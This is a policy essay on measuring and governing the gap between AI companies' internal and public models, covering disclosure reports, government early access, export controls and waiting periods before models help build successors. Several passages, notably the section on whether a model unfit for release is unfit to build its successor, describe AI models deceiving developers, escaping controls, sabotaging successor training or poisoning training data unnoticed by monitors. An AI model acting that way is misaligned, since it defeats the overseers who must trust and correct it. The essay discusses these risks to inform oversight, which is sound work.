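Reporting the backward lag would reveal much less. The evaluator could certify that 12 May was the first day Alder's staff had a model as good as today's best public one. This would show how long insiders have been ahead, but not how good their newest model is. Competitors could estimate that by multiplying the lag by the usual pace of progress, but only roughly.

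Since a lag misses sudden jumps, the evaluator could also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gap is larger than 10 points. By answering yes, the evaluator would warn the public that the gap was unusually large without revealing the score.

The certificate would be of little use if Alder could choose which model to show. Evaluators would need records of which models answered staff requests and how much computing power each used. They would also have to run some of the tests themselves, with the public model's filters on. Results supplied by the company, such as those METR used in its autumn study of Anthropic, would be a weaker basis for a certificate.

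With a bare certificate, readers must also trust the evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. She concedes that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled methods for assessing. Two dates and two scores need less interpretation than evidence about that risk, but the lag still depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. An evaluator should therefore publish that rule, the tests and the computing budgets, even if the scores stay secret.

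The evaluator could publish the secret scores once Alder had released a model at least as good as the one it was protecting. Outsiders could then compare the scores with the earlier certificates and see whether the evaluator had been careful.

Evaluators who work with several companies could also estimate an exclusive lead, which no company can calculate alone, but their confidentiality rules might prevent it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This protects each developer, but few people can then compare two developers' non-public models. The companies would have to agree in advance to let a small group make that comparison.

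### What would disclosure cost?

A general score reveals little about how a company achieved it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published results for unreleased models in late 2026, so neither seems to treat such figures as a vital secret. Details of algorithms or training would be far more useful to a competitor, but a report on the gap doesn't need to include them. Companies could reveal even less by reporting a range, such as "170 to 174", although ranges make trends harder to see. A score that rose by one point a quarter could take more than a year to reach the next range, and a tiny improvement could look like a jump if it crossed a boundary.

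Publishing the figures might make competitors race harder. If Birch learned that Alder was 10 points ahead, it might skip safety tests to catch up, though it might relax if it had feared a bigger lead. A three-month delay would give Birch an outdated target, about 6 points behind Alder's newest model if scores were rising by 24 points a year. But the public would get the same outdated score. The delay would be harmless if progress were slow, but could make the score nearly useless as a warning if progress were fast.

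Disclosure could also help thieves choose a target, especially if a company reported an extraordinary score in cyber offence. A general score adds less risk, because spies already know which few companies have the best models. Sending confidential reports to evaluators or officials creates more places to steal them from. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and run up a large bill with it. It also disclosed that others had probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. An organisation that held several companies' secret scores would be a more attractive target.

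Testing should add little work for companies that already monitor their models as the accord requires. They would need to run the same tests on their internal and public models four times a year, under comparable conditions. Frequent outside checks may be harder to arrange than frequent test scores, because skilled evaluators are scarcer than computing power. Small developers could be exempt unless they trained a model large enough to matter.

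Confidential reporting would avoid several of these problems. Cotra and her interviewer discussed a government agency that would collect the data privately, much as a central bank collects information from banks to judge risk to the whole financial system. Cotra doubts this would be enough, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and need to debate them openly. A small agency with few technical experts might also be slow to understand the evidence or struggle to convince others of the danger. She asks how well governments could have contained COVID-19 if nobody else had seen the key data on its spread.

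Companies could also send their figures to a third party that published only an industry total. Cotra thinks people would guess which company was responsible for what, because there are so few companies. For example, if three companies' gaps added up to 24 points, a company with a gap of 6 would know that the other two had 18 between them. If it then heard a rumour about one company's gap, it could work out the other's.

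The average also obscures the most worrying case, a large gap at one company. Gaps of 2, 2 and 20 points have the same average as three gaps of 8. Publishing the largest gap without naming the company would be a better warning, though journalists would soon try to find out which company it was.

### A sample quarterly disclosure

The table shows a minimal report from Alder for the quarter ending 30 September. **All the figures are invented.** The embedded evaluator would receive every line in full, along with the supporting records.

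| Line | Full entry (invented) | What the public receives | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when staff first had a model as good as Alder's best public one | 12 May, a lag of 141 days | Full entry | Full entry |
| Highest internal score on a general index | 171, against 162 for the public model | "170 to 174", with the exact score six months later | Full entry |
| Score on AI research tasks | 64 per cent, against 49 for the public model with its filters on | Whether the difference grew or shrank | Full entry |
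| Score on cyber offence | 58 per cent, against 31 for the public model with its filters on | Whether the difference grew or shrank | Full entry |
| Staff with access to the best internal model | 2,340, down from 3,100 | Whether the number rose or fell | Full entry |
| Code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | 38 per cent | Full entry | Full entry |
| Internal models that have been ahead of Alder's public ones for over 90 days | 1 | Full entry | Full entry |
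| Evaluator's statement | Saw all access records; Alder removed one passage about training | Full entry, without the passage | Full entry, with the passage |

The public would learn how long and roughly how far Alder's staff had been ahead, and whether fewer people were getting access. Competitors would learn little they could copy. The regulator would need the exact scores to see, for example, that the public model's filters caused much of the difference in cyber offence.

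The evaluator could check the report by picking a random day in the quarter and looking at which models handled staff requests. If 15 per cent of the work that day came from a model missing from Alder's list, the company would have to explain why. This check could still miss a model that a few executives ran on rented chips outside the company's systems, unless someone who knew about it spoke up.

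## Can the gap be tracked for governments?

A government can have better AI than its citizens by getting a company's model early, using a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, or training its own. Reports from AI companies would reveal only part of this, and the law lets governments keep much of the rest secret.

### How a government gets ahead

The US has had an official plan for early government access to some AI models since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on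 foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it.

Governments were already testing some models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Testing a model gives officials little advantage unless they also use it for real work. The executive order mentions conditions on use but leaves the details to the framework.

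Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA for offensive cyber operations. He doesn't say which model they used, so it's unclear whether the agency had anything the public lacked.

Mythos 5 is a clearer example of a version with fewer restrictions. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government allowed Anthropic in late June to supply it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Ordinary customers did not regain access even to Fable 5, the version with filters, until 1 July. The agencies therefore had a lead over the public, but they shared it with private companies.

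A government that depends on a supplier also has to accept the supplier's terms. Bove notes that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A state with its own model wouldn't face that kind of refusal. But building a model doesn't create a gap by itself. For example, a research institute owned by the Abu Dhabi government built the Falcon models and published their weights, so anyone could download them.

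### The order to cut off foreign nationals

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them in the US or abroad. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

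Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. A senior official gave Fox Business a different account, complaining that the company's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

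Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the department's order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under a related regulation, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Commerce cited both powers, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

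Access to a model may not count as an export. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software was not an export.

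Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order, that foreign developers could use a model's answers to train a copy, but still finds the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. An article on the legal site Lawfare was more favourable, calling the framework at least "facially plausible". No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane was Legion's law firm, so its criticism of the order may not be impartial.

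The order is no longer in force. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restrictions, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane quotes the department's warning that it could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In November, the department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) describes as covering advanced chips and servers, not models.

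The table shows the best Anthropic model available to each group.

| Group | Under the order as written | 13 to 25 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American customers | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| Foreign customers without a licence | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| Approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5, except for foreign staff | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |

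As written, the order would have created a gap between Americans and foreigners. Anthropic's shutdown removed that gap by taking the models away from both. The June exemption then created a gap between organisations the government had approved and everyone else. That gap lasted about five days, and federal agencies were among those with access. The government changed only who could use existing models, so none of this required a better one.

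Counting other companies' products makes the gap smaller, since anyone could still buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But OpenAI was also restricting its newest model, which Spencer Fane identifies as GPT-5.6. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. For a few weeks that summer, the government therefore had a say in who could use the newest models from two leading companies.

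### Secrecy and missing release dates

The executive order rules out compulsory licensing, so a company can in theory decline to give the government early access, though it might not feel free to. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order's process. Anthropic had already promised expanded early access for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

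If most developers do the same, the date the government first gets each model will matter a great deal, but officials may lawfully keep it secret. They have been secretive even about the rules. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met their August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies either.

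CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the secrecy from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

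An agency's special version may also never go on sale, so there may be no release date to end the count. The gap then runs from the version's first real use until the public can buy something at least as good, as with a company's unreleased models.

Classified data makes the size of the gap harder to measure. Suppose a navy's model can identify submarines from secret sonar recordings and the public model can't. The navy may have a better model, or it may have the same model and access to the recordings. An auditor could find out which by running the public model on the same recordings inside a secure building. If the public model did as well, the advantage would come entirely from the data, which the navy had before it had AI.

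The gap could even be negative, since the AI a government uses in secret may be worse than what the public has. An agency may take so long to approve software for a classified network that its analysts use last year's model while the public uses this year's.

### Ahead of whom?

A government's AI capabilities can be compared with those of the public or of other groups. Suppose a country's intelligence agencies use a model that scores 171 on a general index. This score is invented, as are the others here.

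| Compared with | Best model available to them | Agencies' lead | What the lead affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 162 | 9 points | Whether journalists and citizens can scrutinise the state |
| Opposition parties | 162 | 9 points | Whether elections are fair |
| The legislature | 160 | 11 points | Whether it can check what officials tell it |
| The courts | 155 | 16 points | Whether judges can assess evidence produced with AI |
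| A hostile state | 169 | 2 points | Whether the country can defend itself |

A minister could truthfully say that the country was barely ahead of its enemies, and a judge that the state was far ahead of the courts. The figure for the hostile state is also the least reliable in the table, because it comes from espionage and could easily be wrong by more than two points.

These leads can change separately. If the agencies gave the legislature's staff secure access to their model, the lead over the legislature would fall to zero, while the lead over the hostile state would stay at two. This is a good reason to publish, or at least record, more than one comparison.

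A score is less useful for opposition parties, because the agencies' lead does them little harm if the governing party can't use the agencies' models in a campaign. Forethought recommends a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Checking compliance would require records of who used the models and for what.

### Who could hold the figures?

A legislative committee is the natural place to send classified figures, because it can question officials in private and often influences their budgets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's July hearing with Kessler shows how much a committee can learn even in public. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order against Anthropic, because the law didn't require them to. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and he said another part of the Commerce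 Department was responsible for the technical assessment.

Members therefore learned how the department had made its decision, but not whether its evidence was good. A closed session might have produced better answers, though few politicians could judge a disputed test result by themselves. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

An inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct from inside a department, could check access records and contracts to see when staff started using a model, how many had access and who approved the removal of any safeguards. Interviews could reveal whether the model had uses that weren't recorded. But an inspector general usually sees only one department, and in the US the president can remove inspectors general.

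Auditors with security clearance could measure the gap by running the same tests on the agency's model and the best public one. They would still need a complete list of the agency's models, and the agency could leave one out. For models bought from a company, the auditors could check the list against the supplier's delivery records. If the state had built a model itself, they would have to look for unexplained spending on chips, electricity and engineers.

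The best arrangement would probably combine all three. Auditors would supply the scores, and inspectors general the access records, to a committee that could demand explanations. The committee could then tell the public, without naming the agency or the model, whether any agency had been ahead for more than 90 days. This might help an enemy a little, but much less than publishing a score in cyber offence would.

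### When is a government's lead legitimate?

A government has good reasons to want better AI than the public has. Early access gives defenders time to fix software flaws before criminals have the same tools. The June executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also lawfully keep other technology secret, because an enemy that knows about a new capability can copy it or prepare for it. On this view, a gap between the state's AI and the public's often means the state is doing its job.

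But this argument justifies a lead over criminals and hostile states. It doesn't justify putting a few officials ahead of everyone else in their own government. A nine-point gap could mean that 4,000 analysts are using a better model under rules that an inspector enforces, or that five aides to the head of government are using one with no records. Forethought warns that senior officials could demand exclusive access on security grounds, and recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The number of users, their positions and who can inspect their work therefore matter more here than the size of the gap.

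Wider access increases the security risk, because every extra person with clearance could leak the model's secrets or become a target for spies. Oversight also fails if the head of government's own party controls the committee and doesn't want to know. Giving opposition members the same right to see the figures and call in the auditors would make it harder for the committee to stay silent.

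## Is a large gap a warning or a precaution, and what should follow?

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei described two decisions that Anthropic had made for safety. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, which automatically detect misuse, weren't yet good enough. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, so staff could make only limited use of it while testing continued, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Pausing releases tends to widen the gap between internal and public models, while delaying internal deployment tends to narrow it. A company that wanted its best model for itself might also pause releases, but it would have little reason to limit its own staff's use.

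### Why the best model might stay inside

Safety work can delay a model's public release for months. Engineers have to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, build safety classifiers, and find people to try to bypass them. More capable models need better safeguards, so a careful company's gap may be widest just after its biggest advance.

A model may also cost too much to offer widely. *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a LessWrong post (AdamYedidia, 2026), cites figures that Patel took from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. The firm also estimated that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power went on training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's figures and could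 be far off. They are consistent with a shortage of chips, but also with a company keeping more of its computing power for its own use.

Ordinary product work also takes time. Patel lists designing the interface, preparing the model for outside cloud services, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model for tasks such as making slides. A model that only writes research code for staff needs none of this, so a company may never finish it as a product.

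Companies may also delay a release because they fear helping rivals or, Patel adds, because they fear the public's reaction. He thinks AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each release then threatens more jobs, companies may expect a political backlash that quiet internal use would not provoke.

A bid for exclusive power could look the same as a precaution from outside, with a strong model, no release date and a statement about safety. A company can also have mixed motives, sincerely fearing a model while profiting from being the only one to have it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that some researchers are wary of Anthropic's pattern of warnings. One call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

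### Project Glasswing

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to organisations it chose, which gave them a head start on attackers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a LessWrong post marking a year since the book of that name, describes the project as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

The case for such a head start is strong. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker may well finish first. A head start also benefits people beyond the chosen partners, because a patch for a popular web browser protects everyone who uses it.

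But Glasswing also let Anthropic choose who could prepare. Suppose two firms sell payroll software and only the first is in the programme. The first firm fixes 40 flaws in its software, while the second doesn't know that it has just as many. When comparable models reach the public, criminals attack the second firm and its customers move to the first. Even if nobody at Anthropic wanted this result, a private company would have made a decision about public safety that usually falls to a government, and the second firm would have had nobody to appeal to.

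Glasswing made access to Mythos Preview less exclusive but did not shrink the internal-public gap. The public would have waited 105 days for a comparable model whether Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with no partners or a thousand. A second measure, covering how many outside organisations have the model and who chose them, would capture the difference.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a large gap should change someone's mind. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that of 1,000 AI companies, 50 are trying to gain exclusive power, 500 hold models back for safety and 450 do neither.

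| Type of company | Number | Share with a large gap | Number with a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking exclusive power | 50 | 90 per cent | 45 |
| Holding models back for safety | 500 | 70 per cent | 350 |
| Neither | 450 | 20 per cent | 90 |

Of the 485 companies with a large gap, 45 are seeking exclusive power. A regulator who learns only that a company has a large gap should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is seeking such power from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent (45 in 485), which is still low.

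The same calculation in terms of odds is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of power-seekers with a large gap ÷ share of other companies with one)

Before we know the size of a company's gap, the odds that it is a power-seeker are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Large gaps occur at 90 per cent of the power-seekers and at 440 of the other 950 companies, or 46 per cent. They are therefore about 1.9 times as common among power-seekers, so finding one raises the odds to 1.9 to 19, or about 1 to 10.

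If companies never held models back for safety, only 20 per cent of the cautious group would have large gaps. The multiplier would be 4.5 instead of 1.9, and the chance would be 19 per cent. A large gap is therefore a weaker warning in an industry with many cautious companies.

A small gap is more informative here, because it lowers the chance that a company is seeking power from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent (5 of the 515 companies with small gaps). This is reassuring only if the figures are reported honestly.

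Suppose the regulator also learns that only a few executives can now use the best model and that the company has shut out its evaluators. If both are true of 27 of the 45 power-seekers with large gaps and 11 of the other 440 companies, the chance that such a company is seeking power is 27 in 38, or 71 per cent. Most of the evidence in this example comes from the restricted access and the exclusion of evaluators.

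### Facts that would separate the cases

Four facts would help an investigator to interpret a large gap.

| Fact | Fits a precaution | Fits a bid for power |
|---|---|---|
| What staff use the model for | Testing, fixing flaws and safety research | Political strategy, attacks on competitors, or secret projects |
| Who uses it | A test team at first, then more staff as the checks succeed | Fewer people over time, chosen for loyalty or rank |
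| Rivals' progress | Several rivals have internal models as good | No rival is close, and the lead is growing |
| Outside checks | Evaluators see the access records and publish their findings | The company refuses access or withdraws it |

None of these signs is conclusive. Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos Preview for its first 24 hours, so a low number of users may just mean that a company is being careful. How that number changes over time is more revealing. Building the next model is also ambiguous, because it is normal work for an AI company and also the most likely way to extend a lead.

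Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If he is right, a gap of several months at one company gave it little exclusive power in November 2026. But he was arguing that a delay at Anthropic had hurt the company a lot, and that argument is stronger if leads are small.

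The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would combine several kinds of evidence on how unequally companies, governments and other groups can shape AI. It could reflect control of chips, money or regulation, which the gap between two models leaves out. But a single score could hide the reason for a change, so an investigator would still need the separate figures.

### Making companies wait

To slow the loop in which AI builds better AI, Amodei mainly proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full passage, as well as Anthropic's plan to adopt, on its own, an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier.

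The wait covers only one kind of work, so staff could still use the new model to test safeguards or write ordinary software. The measured gap might therefore not shrink at all, but it would do less to widen the next one.

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop trying to build superintelligence, finds a 14-day wait almost laughably short. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's experiment would then delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

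The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put the waits into its computer model. The table gives the results from Eli Lifland, who works there, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). It also includes estimates from Gould and Bostock, who ran the model themselves, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
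|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
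| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Starting one model's pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays are modest because research continues during the wait with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 10 per cent faster, researchers could use it to do in about 54.5 days what takes 60 days with the old one, so a 60-day wait sets research back about five and a half days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait sets it back 30 days. A fixed wait therefore slows progress most when AI is speeding it up most, which is presumably what Amodei meant by calling the wait a "control rod".

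For the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic keeps it in place throughout the acceleration of AI research. His estimated delays are medians from very wide ranges. The starting point also matters, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, according to Lifland and colleagues.

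Changing one assumption can move the forecast more than any of these waits. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a model derived from the group's and assumed that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research has real value. This moved the forecast date for an AI that outperforms top experts across the board from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is four times the longest delay in the table.

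Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial", but he was thinking of the race between companies, in which launching six weeks late can lose customers. The last row of the table gives Lifland's estimate for the overall pace of progress, which hardly changes if the researchers keep working during the delay. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei hoped in his first essay that pacing might provide an extra year or two, and conclude that his current proposals would provide much less.

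A company could avoid a wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a good solution, a stricter rule under which developers would compare each new snapshot with the last model that completed its wait. If Alder's approved model scores 160 and its next five snapshots each gain 1 point, the fifth is 5 points above the approved one. Before using a snapshot for anything except safety testing, Alder would have to send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot's weights and wait 10 days, a period that might later rise to 90. The fingerprint would stop Alder from changing the model after the wait began.

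Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a ban on early internal use needs audited records of how a company uses its chips. Otherwise, the company could comply on the chips that auditors watch and run forbidden research on the others.

### Patel's amendment

Patel would let a company use a model to build its successor only after ordinary customers had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He expects this to help developers find and fix faults in their models' behaviour, show the public and governments what AI can do, prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the leading company, and calm the race between companies. The public version could have filters, even one that refuses requests for help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research only if Fable had been on sale.

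Claude Mythos Preview shows how much stricter Patel's rule is than Amodei's. If Amodei's waiting period had started when staff got wide access on 24 February 2026, the model could have helped to build its successor from 25 April under a 60-day wait, or from 25 May under a 90-day one. Under Patel's rule, counting Claude Fable 5 as the public version, the earliest date would have been 7 September, 90 days after Fable's release. If the waiting period had paused while export controls kept Fable off sale, the date would have moved to 26 September. Under this rule, though, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to release Fable sooner.

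The export controls also show a weakness in the amendment. A government that could block a release could also stop a company from using its own model for research. An official could use that power to help a favoured competitor or to force a company to do something else.

Brinton thinks developers should use only publicly released models for internal research, and that this rule would leave companies with enough revenue and let the US keep its lead over China. Patel's stricter rule, which requires a model to have been public for 90 days first, would often reverse the gap. At 24 points of progress a year, a typical model that had been public for 90 days would be about 6 points behind the newest, so customers might have a better model than the one developers were using to build the next.

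### Is a model unfit for release unfit to build its successor?

Patel's main argument is that a company shouldn't trust a model with AI research if it doesn't trust the model with the public. He compares this to keeping a pit bull away from the park because it's too dangerous, then leaving it at home with a baby. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, the company can't rely on them to notice AI agents poisoning the training data of future models. A successor would also have all of the current model's dangerous capabilities, and more.

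Whether he is right depends on why the company is holding the model back.

| Reason for holding the model back | Is it also a reason not to use it for AI research? |
|---|---|
| It deceives its developer or escapes its controls | Yes, and a stronger one |
| It obeys dangerous requests | Partly; it depends on whether insiders are trustworthy and watched |
| Its filters refuse too many harmless requests | No |
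| It would help rivals | No |

The argument works well for the first row, which is also what the employees who spoke to Mills described. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that can do that is most dangerous where it could shape its own successor.

Patel's claim that the problems of public release are a subset of the problems of research use is too strong for an obedient model, one that does exactly what people ask, including writing a computer virus. Releasing such a model to 100 million strangers would be reckless, because a few of them would ask for a virus. Giving it to 500 researchers and logging every request is much less risky, because most employees wouldn't ask for one. But an executive planning to seize power would want an obedient model without filters, so internal use is safe only if someone independent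 reads the log.

The argument also fails in the other direction, since a model that is fit for release may still be unsafe to use for building its successor. AdamYedidia says Patel's essay changed his mind substantially, but he doubts that a trouble-free public release is strong evidence that a model is safe for recursive self-improvement. A model might answer customers honestly for 90 days and still sabotage the training of its successor. Patel's filter makes this problem worse, because if the public version refuses frontier AI research, three months of public use would produce hardly any evidence about how the model behaves when doing that research.

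Public release is therefore a useful test of some safeguards but can't replace tests on research tasks. A waiting period could require both.

### Does delaying release make people safer?

The most detailed case against delay is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog that gives one member's own views. It describes AI development as a cycle in which a company uses a model internally to help build a more capable one, releases the new model, and then uses it internally to help build the next. A takeover by an AI or a small group of people might happen only after a release. But the internal model that did the research would already have shaped its successor's goals, so a safety test just before release could come too late.

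Delaying public release also has drawbacks. Society has less time to understand each advance, fewer groups have powerful AI, and outside safety researchers have to study older models. The post argues that a restricted release like Glasswing still has most of these drawbacks. It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The post, from June 2026, tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low.

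That standard is demanding. Criminals with an early copy of Mythos could have shut down hospitals in a dozen cities without causing a global catastrophe, so the defenders' head start was valuable even if humanity was never in danger. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it calls the effect over the next few years unclear and predicts more harm than good in the long run. It also notes that defenders benefit more from a model that finds software flaws than from one that designs pathogens, and that a model can refuse questions about pathogens without hurting defenders much. A long delay for biological abilities and a short one for the rest would therefore be easier to justify than holding everything back.

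The effect on competition is harder to judge. According to the post, the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it would help competitors' research, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's lead. Patel and Brinton, however, think secrecy makes the race worse. Both effects are plausible. Filters on AI research, if they work, would reduce the help to competitors without bringing back secrecy.

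The opposite approach, never releasing the strongest models, would protect the public from the danger in the second row of the table above but would do nothing about the one in the first. It would also make the gap permanent and let a few companies decide which abilities everyone else may have. Anyone who proposes it as a safety measure should therefore accept strict limits on what the companies do with the models. Amodei's proposed law moves in this direction because it would let the government block dangerous internal deployments as well as releases. He wants a well-defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

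### Limits on capability

A stricter rule would limit the capability of the models that companies use for AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months ago or earlier. If Alder's models improve by 24 points a year, its researchers would have to use models about 18 points behind its newest one. This would slow the feedback loop far more than a 60-day wait. It would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next model.

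elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish such a lag from a freeze, which sets a fixed level of capability above which no model may do AI research. The permitted level rises with time under a lag and stays put under a freeze. Either could apply to internal use alone or to public release as well. The choice matters a great deal for the gap. If the limit applied only to AI research inside companies, customers could get new models straight away. If it applied equally to the public, the gap might be close to zero while everyone outside the company's test team went without the best AI.

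They consider a cap on computing power for capability research about as good as a lag, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate very roughly that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustration of a similar policy, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. With that much computing power for customers, a company could no longer cite a chip shortage as the reason for keeping its best model internal.

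According to CyberScoop, Amodei is open to computing limits but prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because that would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland prefers the limits, and thinks people will inevitably dispute whether a particular model is safe enough.

Any of these rules could slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. Parrack's argument supports a 60-day wait better than a slowdown of several years, because the wait requires a much smaller lead.

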